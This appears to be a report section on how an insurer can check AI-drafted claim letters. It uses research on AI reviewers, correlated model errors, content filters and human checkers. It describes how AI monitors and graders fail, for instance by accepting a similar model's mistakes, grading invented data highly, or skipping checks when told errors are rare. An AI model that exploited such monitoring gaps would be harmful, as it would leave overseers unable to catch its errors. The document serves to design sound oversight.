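The AI reviewer needs the draft, the documents behind it and a list of what the letter must contain. It should return a list of errors, since an overall mark can hide them. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked copies of one project, each with a different seeded error (a known error placed deliberately to test whether checkers find it). The unaltered project got 95%. A copy that claimed a cause where its model could only show an association still averaged 93%. Only invented data lowered the average sharply, and one of the seven graders gave even that copy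 100%.

Detailed instructions can double the number of errors an AI reviewer finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent research papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. One was Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers. It found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when given long instructions on what to check. With the long instructions, it also began writing small programs to test the numbers.

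An AI reviewer with access to sources may not open them. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited but never did, and it found at most 27% of the errors in how they described those papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to fetch and read the cited papers, and it found 47%. Skepthical had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training. The insurer's claim files are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so checking its letters is more like checking the astrophysics papers. Its software should give the AI reviewer the policy and the claim record every time.

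The AI reviewer should not receive the maker's reasoning. If the maker explains that a €300 deductible applies because the policy changed in May, the reviewer may accept the explanation instead of comparing the figure with the policy. The evidence for this is thin, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions a pilot in which AI reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier stages and merely confirmed them. When the maker is an agent, the reviewer still needs the record of what the agent did.

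The insurer also has to decide what the AI reviewer may do alone. Letting it hold a letter back is fairly safe, since a mistake takes up four minutes of somebody's time. Letting it approve letters is riskier, and if it corrects a letter, it becomes one of that letter's makers. The person who writes the maker's prompt should not also write the reviewer's, because someone who wrongly believes last year's fee still applies would put that fee in both prompts.

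### The same model, a related one or a competitor's

The simplest arrangement is to have the model that wrote the letter check it in a fresh session, a new conversation that contains the letter but not the exchange that produced it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a reason to expect this to help. Tsui showed 14 open models the same errors, sometimes in their own answer and sometimes in the user's message. The models were on average 64.5% less likely to correct an error when it appeared to be their own.

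But Tsui had inserted those errors. When the models saw their own mistakes presented as somebody else's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. A fresh session can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that reviews in a fresh session were better than reviews in the original one, but the difference was no longer significant after Song excluded one run of uncertain origin.

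A different model is more useful as a checker if its mistakes differ from the first model's, but models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

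Other things being equal, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than two models from different developers. Using a second model from another developer is therefore worthwhile, but most of the shared errors remain. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, so two excellent models may be less independent than two mediocre ones.

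This overlap affects how models judge each other's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate. If the insurer's maker misreads an exclusion clause, a similar model may well accept the misreading.

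Song's main experiment is closer to the insurer's situation, because the models had to find errors in longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five seeded errors. Claude and three models from other developers then looked for the 150 errors in a total of 900 sessions.

Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two models' misses were far from independent, with a correlation *r* of about 0.31 by the formula used earlier for two people.

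GPT-5.4 may simply be a better reviewer, so the gain may not come from the change of developer alone. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, found fewer errors than Claude did. Song's matching software may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it compared them with Korean descriptions and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Claude was the best reviewer of its own code, but the other developers' models did better on the tutorials, which are more like letters than code is.

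If the insurer uses several AI reviewers, it should have a person check a letter whenever any one of them objects, rather than let them decide by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

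### What AI reviewers find and miss

Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

Litvak concludes that the systems' misses are only partly correlated, and that combining systems is a good way to find more errors. The correlation still limits the gain, because if the eleven systems in the ranking had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. Some of them were versions of the same model, which explains part of the overlap. Running the same model three times did not find additional errors.

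The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Song's reviewers also did poorly on omissions, finding roughly 14% to 21% of the missing functions but 35% to 58% of the factual errors. A refusal letter that leaves out the customer's right to appeal has the same kind of fault. A list of required contents gives the AI reviewer specific items to check, although neither experiment tested such a list.

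Catch rates also depend heavily on the model. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical had the highest catch rate in astrophysics, at 71%, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had the highest in machine learning, at 81%.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody has established how many of the comments that matched no seeded error were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The researchers relied partly on other AI models to judge the flags, and those models may make some of the same mistakes as the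 reviewers.

An AI reviewer can create a lot of work even when few of its flags are false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only 3% were clearly false. If an AI reviewer made seven valid but trivial remarks about each of the insurer's letters, staff would have 7,000 remarks to read every week. The reviewer's instructions therefore have to define a material error, and the insurer should count how many sound letters the reviewer holds back.

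AI reviewers and people tend to notice different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature journals. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for an AI and a person and 3% for two people. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. The insurer would therefore probably gain more by pairing an AI reviewer with a person than with a second AI reviewer. But people also differ in what they consider worth mentioning, so these figures don't measure how often they miss the same error.

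### A reviewer told that errors are rare

An AI reviewer can skip checks even though it doesn't get bored. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model review short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts. The model could look up each figure. Lijo told it that a look-up would take three minutes and that a missed error would take up ten hours.

In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a seeded error. When the instructions stated this rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no error through. When the stated rate was 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

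The model's choice was reasonable given the numbers it had. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, while a 3% risk of a ten-hour problem would lose 18 minutes on average. The problem was that the error rate was false, and warning the model to treat it as unverified did little to help. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

This failure is easier to prevent in a model than in a person. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer was not told the maker's record and looked up every figure in all 20 drafts. The insurer can leave the error rate out of the prompt and have its software reject any review without the required look-ups. Lijo tested only one reviewer model on one kind of document, so the insurer should run a similar test on its own letters.

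### When a person checks after a machine

The insurer could have the AI reviewer read each letter and mark whatever looks wrong before the human checker sees it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received pictures with the faults already marked, supposedly by a robot that had inspected the boards but in fact by the researchers.

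The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, it missed five faults. The students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

Both groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered around 90% of it. The researchers suspect that the students who worked with the robot looked at the faults without taking them in. If so, recording whether the insurer's checkers open the policy would identify those who skip the check, but not those who read it inattentively.

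The finding is tentative because the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that the robot made people more careful. The robot also helped overall. If the students left its correct marks in place, they ended up with about 94 of the 96 faults marked, compared with about 77 for students working alone.

An AI reviewer as accurate as that robot would be worth having even if it made people less attentive, but a weaker one might not be. Suppose the insurer's checker loses attention to the same degree and so catches about 55% of the errors instead of 70%. The AI reviewer then has to find about a third of the 50 errors to make up for the loss. If it finds 60% and its misses are independent of the checker's, about 9 errors go out, compared with 15 when the checker works alone. If the checker can't see the AI's marks and keeps catching 70%, only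 6 go out. The AI's verdict should therefore stay hidden until the person has entered theirs.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast screening, radiologists who could see an AI system's marks did better than pairs of radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In AI-supported screening, an AI system first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them.

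AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got the all-clear. With AI, slightly fewer cancers came to light between screenings (82 compared with 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

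The AI selected the examinations that needed a second reader and supported whoever read them, rather than simply replacing the second radiologist. The trial compared the two procedures as a whole, so it can't show how much the AI's marks contributed. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers stresses that the procedure still requires at least one radiologist and that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

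*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different arrangement, in which the AI was a third reader and the radiologists did not see its result, much as the insurer's checkers would not see the AI reviewer's verdict. This also did better than conventional reading. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers used past British mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with a Google system. Reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. But when they tried the system at 12 working sites, the new cases differed from the old ones and its threshold needed recalibrating.

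These results don't carry over directly to AI-written letters, mainly because an AI reviewer can share the misconceptions of the AI that wrote the letter. The screening system didn't have this problem, because no AI system produced the mammograms. It also had one narrow task, for which its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. A letter can be wrong in many unrelated ways, and if a clause is missing, there is no suspicious area to mark.

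Screening programmes also learn about many of the cancers they miss. The Swedish researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that appeared. An insurer may never hear about a wrong letter if the customer believes it, so it can't assume that the letters the AI rates as low-risk are low-risk. It would need people to check a sample of them before relying on the ratings.

### When an AI reviewer can replace the second person

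Where a rule requires two people, or the law requires meaningful human involvement, the insurer can add an AI reviewer but cannot use it to replace the people.

Where no such rule applies, an AI reviewer is best used as the second checker for routine letters. Having a second person check the insurer's 800 routine letters was too expensive, at about €571 per error caught. With the catch rate and false alarms assumed at the start, an AI reviewer would catch 2.4 of the six errors left in those letters, at about €86 each. Most of these errors are wrong names, dates or amounts, which the AI can compare with a record and the insurer can usually correct later.

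A second person should still check letters about refusals and large settlements, because an AI reviewer may find the maker's faulty reasoning convincing. The AI can still read these letters as a third checker, with its flags hidden until both people have finished.

The insurer might also consider replacing the first person with an AI reviewer, but it should first run the AI reviewer alongside its human checkers for several weeks and compare which real errors each one finds. The best AI reviewers caught 71% to 81% of the seeded errors, and the insurer's own checker catches 70%. But the seeded errors were deliberate changes to papers written by researchers, so they are a poor guide to the mistakes that a model makes when writing a letter and a similar model misses.

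People remain accountable for the letters under any arrangement. The human checker answers for what they approved. A named manager should answer for the decision to use an AI reviewer instead of a second person. That manager needs the authority to suspend the AI reviewer and regular figures on what it misses. If the manager removes the second person to save money, it would be unfair to blame the remaining checker for every error the AI misses. The approval record should give the AI reviewer's model, version and verdict in a separate field, so that nobody mistakes its verdict for a second person's signature.

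## Automated content filters compared with a second person

The insurer's checkers and AI reviewer look mainly for factual errors, so the insurer still needs a way to find the five letters a week with inappropriate content. An automated filter can check all 1,000 letters very cheaply, but how much it catches depends heavily on the type of filter and on what is wrong with the letter.

### How the main filters work

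The simplest filter is a list of rules. Software searches each letter for forbidden words or patterns, such as two alphabetic characters followed by six digits, and flags any letter that contains one. Reviewers can easily see why a rule flagged something, but a rule can't allow for context. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no word that a list would normally forbid.

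Personal-data detectors combine such patterns with software that recognises names and addresses from the surrounding words. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used detector, labels each detail it finds by type, such as person or date. Broad patterns produce many false alarms. In the tests for a rival tool, *SurrogateShield* (2026), only 51% of Presidio's birth-date flags were right, because its rule matches every date.

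Nearly every claim letter rightly contains the recipient's own personal data, so the insurer's software has to compare each personal detail it finds with the recipient's record and flag any that don't match. This works well for names and policy numbers but is harder for a diagnosis that appears without a name, since the filter would need the claim file to tell whose it is.

To train a classifier, people label thousands of texts as acceptable or not, and the program learns which combinations of words go with each label. The classifier then scores a new text, often between 0 and 1, for each category, such as threats or hate. It can catch abuse that contains no forbidden word, but only in the categories its developers chose.

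A language model can instead apply a written policy. The insurer might write that a letter must not speculate about a customer's honesty, and the model would return a verdict on each letter with its reasoning. Unlike an AI reviewer, the model doesn't compare the letter with the claim file. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when the subject is subtle, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

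OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes the models' drawbacks. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the models' reasoning may refer to rules that are not in the policy. The models are also slow. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own policy model should examine.

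### Tools that check citations

Citation tools check either whether a source exists or whether it supports the text. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes three steps for checking that a source exists. The software tests whether the link or identifier works, whether the title and authors match, and whether the other details agree across several indexes. A person should look at any citation that fails, because indexes have gaps.

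*HALLMARK* (2026) tested a tool that caught 82% of the faulty citations and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the sound ones. The tool could not verify 12% to 14% of the entries. It was developed alongside the test, so it may do worse on other material. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also reports false alarms. A second check by an AI model with web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real.

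To answer the second question, a tool has to obtain the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports 71% agreement on its verdicts for real manuscripts, with a median running time of 11 minutes per manuscript. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that a source may support the main claim but not its details, and that a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" does not show this.

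In Deloitte's Australian report, an existence test could have exposed the two invented books but might have passed the court order, which was real.

### How a threshold trades misses against false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags a letter. A high threshold lets milder cases through, while a low one stops more harmless letters. Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of mistake at once, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

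Suppose the insurer's filter catches 90% of the five inappropriate letters and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995. It finds 4.5 inappropriate letters a week and raises about 20 false alarms, so only about 18% of its flags are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = *q* × *c* / (*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

where *q* is the share of letters with inappropriate content, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of other letters that it wrongly flags. Here *q* is 0.005, *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.02.

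Most of the flags are wrong because inappropriate letters are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 letters were inappropriate, the same filter would flag 90 of them and 18 acceptable letters, so 83% of its flags would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. When one view in 1,000 involves forbidden content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong.

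The filter is still good value for the insurer. A person needs about 98 minutes to check the week's 24 flags, at four minutes each. This costs €73, or €16 for each inappropriate letter found. The next table compares this threshold with two others, using invented catch rates of 60% and 98%.

| Threshold | Inappropriate letters caught | Letters missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Cost of checking flags |
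|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 2 | 5 | 38% | €24 |
| Middle | 4.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 18% | €73 |
| Low | 4.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 5% | €313 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 1.5 more bad letters, at about €33 per letter. Lowering it again catches another 0.4, at €600 per letter. Even that could be worth paying to keep someone's illness private, but a person who checks 104 flags to find five bad letters may stop taking the flags seriously.

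### Tests of moderation services and models

The assumed 90% and 2% are generous for many filters. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services that used more than five million queries. Half of the texts in each test set were hateful. The results for three of the services varied considerably with the type of text.

| Service | Open hate in long comments: missed | Open hate: false alarms | Implied hate: missed | Implied hate: false alarms |
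|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

All three missed far more when the hatred was implied, for instance through a stereotype. Google's service also classified 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were, and it wrongly flagged many harmless texts about disabled people. Errors of this kind would be serious for an insurer, whose letters often have to mention a disability, because disabled customers could wait longer for their letters than everyone else.

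Perspective did poorly on implied hate partly because of its threshold. It classified only 62% of these texts correctly, when guessing would have achieved 50%. But given one hateful and one harmless text at random, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. The insurer should therefore set the threshold using a sample of its own letters instead of accepting the supplier's default.

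Language models used as filters differ just as much. Hu tested a range of models on about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Dedicated filters raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's built-in policy covers only four kinds of harm, so it missed much of the harmful content outside those four.

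OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was more balanced, missing 19.4% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagging 9.7% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would miss one of the insurer's five inappropriate letters each week and raise about 97 false alarms. Most of the models in the test are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current ones would probably do better. But companies still build products on small models because they are cheap and fast, so the insurer should ask which model a filter uses before buying it.

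The same filter can miss too much unsafe content in one test and flag too much safe content in another. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters on the prompts, reasoning and answers of AI models, and found that the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. When Hu swapped the order of the two possible answers in the question, the more common type of error reversed in four of 12 comparisons.

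Performance also varies by language. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by the developer of a competing filter, reports a test on 72,229 texts in six languages. On one measure, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8%, compared with 17.8% to 29.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard. But Llama Guard 4's F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 13 to 15 points below that of the developer's larger filter in English. The gap was wider in other languages, so a Dutch insurer can't rely on a filter's English results.

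Some of the measured errors are disagreements among careful readers about what counts as harmful, which no filter can be expected to settle. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) created test texts, many of them deliberately borderline, in 13 language settings and labelled them by agreement among five AI models. People who spoke the languages agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

Applying several policies at once is harder still. In OpenAI's internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got all the labels right for only 46.3% of texts. This measure is strict, since one wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong, but the insurer would still be wise to test each policy separately first.

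### Tests of personal-data detectors

In claim letters, leaked personal data is probably a greater risk than hate speech, and the older tools for finding it can be weak. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio, one of these older tools, found only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of the details that appeared only in part. In *PIIBench* (2026), it caught 13% of personal details overall, counting only those where it marked the exact words and the right type.

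Presidio did better on mathematics tutoring conversations, where it found as many as 78% of the personal details. But only about a quarter of its flags were right, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), because it mistook mathematical notation for identifying numbers. Claim letters could cause similar confusion because they are full of amounts, dates and clause numbers.

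Newer language models have improved quickly on at least one part of the task, recognising ambiguous names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested models on names that a reader could mistake for something else. An addendum reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92% to 93% of them with no false detections. The best arrangement for the insurer is probably an exact rule for customer and policy numbers, which can be checked against the record, and a language model for names, illnesses and family circumstances.

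### People and models on the same material

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Zefr, the company behind the study, helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos.

| Reviewer | Risky videos caught | Flags that were right | Cost |
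|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 87% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more than the human reviewers did, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. The comparison may favour the reviewers, because they also produced the labels and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample.

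The model also looks better on these videos than it would at the insurer, because more than half of them were risky. Going by the published figures, it wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the safe videos. If only one video in 200 were risky, as with the insurer's letters, about 98% of the model's flags would be wrong.

Several of the models' mistakes came from a misleading word. Two models linked a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, to drugs. All six linked a Japanese video about caffeine addiction to drugs. The models were generally worse at languages other than English. Human reviewers also made mistakes. One did not classify a video about a fictional serial killer as violent, although every model did.

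At Pinterest, the gap between people and models was smaller. Dobi and colleagues report that a model labelling content under a written policy came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy and cost about 95% less. Pinterest uses these labels to estimate how much forbidden content its users see, not to remove posts, so a single wrong label harms nobody. But if an insurer holds back a letter because of a wrong label, it delays somebody's claim.

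Meta reports the opposite ranking. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company's AI caught over twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These results come from Meta's own early tests, when it was planning to rely less on outside moderators, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March. Meta still leaves the most complex and high-stakes decisions to people.

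### What platforms report under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a later regulation specifies three figures: accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of forbidden content that the system catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

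| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare, as YouTube's row shows. A system can classify 98.9% of content correctly while missing almost everything it is meant to catch. At the insurer, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate.

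Recall is more informative, but only if the company knows what its system missed, and TikTok's figure may leave out much of that. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same period. This matches the reported recall exactly, which suggests that TikTok counted only violations that a person or system eventually found, so undetected violations would not lower the figure.

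TikTok (2025) reported a moderation accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The drop to 91.8% in the next report probably reflects a different calculation more than a sudden decline. Among the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram published figures for all 24 official EU languages.

Appeals also provide evidence of errors. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It disagreed with 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech (Euronews, 2026).

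These percentages can't serve as error rates for filters, because people appeal mainly when they believe a decision is wrong, and some of the decisions came from human moderators. They do show that a platform's own precision figure doesn't establish that its decisions were right. If the insurer asks the people who run its filter to judge the filter's flags, it may get a similarly favourable answer.

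### Where each kind of check is strongest

Unlike a second person, filters don't tire, and they cover every letter, including the ones a hurried checker would skim. Rules and classifiers also treat every letter the same way, but this means a filter that misses a phrase will miss it in every letter until somebody changes the settings.

Filters also spare people from disturbing material. Levi and colleagues cite research on the psychological harm that moderation can cause, and Pinterest uses models for bulk labelling partly to reduce its reviewers' exposure. The insurer's letters are milder than what moderators see, but a filter could send a letter with graphic details of an injury to one trained person rather than whoever is next on the rota.

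The table compares a second person with the two kinds of software. Its last column distinguishes measured results from reasoning and from the invented figures in the insurer example. The measurements come from different tasks, so the percentages in a row can't be used to rank the checks.

| | Second person | Automated filter | AI reviewer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | Finds them by looking each one up | One citation tool caught 82% | Finds them if it opens the sources | Filter measured, rest reasoning |
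| Wrong facts | Catches 70% | Catches mismatches with a record | The best caught 71% to 81% of seeded errors | AI reviewer measured, person assumed, filter reasoning |
| Omissions | 15 of 20 doctors missed a child's emergency | Catches missing items on a fixed list | Missed most of them in tests | Person and AI reviewer measured, filter reasoning |
| Unauthorised actions | Has to read the agent's log | Blocks actions outside a permitted list | Needs the agent's log | Reasoning |
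| Inappropriate content | Missed 3% of risky videos | Commercial services missed 2% to 75% of hateful texts | Depends on its instructions | Person and filter measured, AI reviewer reasoning |
| Speed | 4 minutes a letter | Almost instant for rules, slower for policy models | Seconds to minutes | Person assumed, rest reasoning |
| Weekly cost for 1,000 letters | €3,000 | €73 to check flags, plus running costs | €266, including checking flags | Invented example |
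| Consistency | Varies with attention and workload | Rules and classifiers repeat the same verdict | Varies with the model and the prompt | Mostly reasoning |
| Explanation | Can give reasons and answer questions | A rule shows the match, a classifier only a score | Gives reasons, which may be wrong | Reasoning |
| Typical failure | Approves without opening the source | Flags harmless words and misses implied meaning | Accepts the maker's plausible mistake | Filter measured, rest partly reasoning |

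A filter is therefore a poor substitute for a second person on factual errors, because it cannot detect that a clause does not justify a refusal unless somebody has written a rule for that particular mistake. A filter is the better choice for inappropriate content, since paying a second person €3,000 to reread every letter in search of five bad ones would cost at least €600 for each one found.

### A layered design for the insurer

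The insurer can run the filter first, have one person check every letter, and have a second person check only the letters where an error would do the most harm. The figures below are part of the invented example.

The filter runs on all 1,000 drafts and uses two of the thresholds from the earlier table. It blocks letters that score above the high threshold, about eight a week, of which three are actually inappropriate. A claims handler has to rewrite the blocked letter or, if the filter was wrong, ask a supervisor to lift the block. Without the second option, five customers a week would wait for a letter because of a false alarm.

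If a letter scores between the middle and high thresholds, the filter holds it for one person trained in privacy and discrimination. It holds about 16 letters a week for this review, and one or two of them are inappropriate. Hu's results support sending uncertain cases to people. When one of the better models, Qwen2.5 32B, passed the half of its decisions with the lowest confidence to a reviewer, the error rate in the other half was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% overall. For OLMo 2 7B, the error rate in the half it kept was still 24.7%, because its confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. Before relying on the filter's scores, the insurer should test whether they separate easy letters from hard ones.

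One person then checks the facts in all 1,000 letters, including any that a handler has rewritten. The software should hide the filter's result from that person, as it should the AI reviewer's verdict, because they might otherwise trust an amount that the filter never checked.

The 200 refusals and large settlements also go to a second person, who checks them blind. The other 800 letters go to the AI reviewer once the first person has approved them. It flags about 42, and a second person checks those. In total, two people review about 242 letters and one person reviews the other 758.

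| Stage | Letters per week | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter runs | 1,000 | Running costs only |
| Filter blocks the letter | 8 | €24 |
| One trained person examines a held letter | 16 | €49 |
| First person checks the facts | 1,000 | €3,000 |
| Second person checks refusals and large settlements | 200 | €600 |
| AI reviewer checks routine letters | 800 | €80 |
| Second person checks the AI reviewer's flags | 42 | €126 |

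The week costs about €3,880, excluding the filter's running costs. If the checks miss errors independently, 6.3 of the 50 factual errors go out, 2.7 in the high-risk letters and 3.6 in the routine ones. Having two people check the facts in every letter would let through only 4.5 but cost about €2,200 more, or roughly €1,200 for each additional error caught. That is hard to justify for routine letters that the insurer can correct afterwards.

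The design is more fragile for the high-risk letters. If the second person catches only 30% of the errors that the first one missed, as in the earlier example of correlated checkers, 6.3 errors go out in those letters instead of 2.7. Money would probably do more good spent on keeping these two checks independent than on a better filter.

About one inappropriate letter every two weeks gets past the filter. The people checking the facts may notice these letters, but how often is unknown, so the insurer should not count on them. It could lower the filter's threshold for the letters most likely to do harm, such as those about health claims, and accept more false alarms there.

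The filter should run once more on the final file, immediately before release. A claims handler can paste the wrong customer's details into a letter while correcting something else, and a second run takes almost no time. If the filter flags a letter that people have already approved, it should not go out until someone has looked at the flag.

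## Measuring what the checks catch and miss

The insurer's layered design lets through 6.3 factual errors a week if each checker catches 70% of the errors they see. That percentage is an assumption, and counting approvals can't confirm it, because an approval shows only that someone pressed a button.

Financial auditors have the same difficulty with managers who sign off reports. The Center for Audit Quality in the United States (CAQ, 2019) advises that a sign-off gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works, so auditors should look at how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, and at what the reviewer concluded. PCAOB (2013), the regulator that inspects audit firms, issued an alert about frequent, significant deficiencies in their audits of internal controls, including in how they tested managers' reviews.

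### Rejection rates, review times and disagreements

Checkers with very different accuracy can have nearly the same rejection rate. If 50 of 1,000 letters contain factual errors, a perfect checker would reject those 50. A checker who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound letters would reject about 54 letters, 35 of them faulty and about 19 sound. Someone who rejected 50 letters at random would stop two or three of the faulty ones.

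A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system or agreed with it after thinking about each case.

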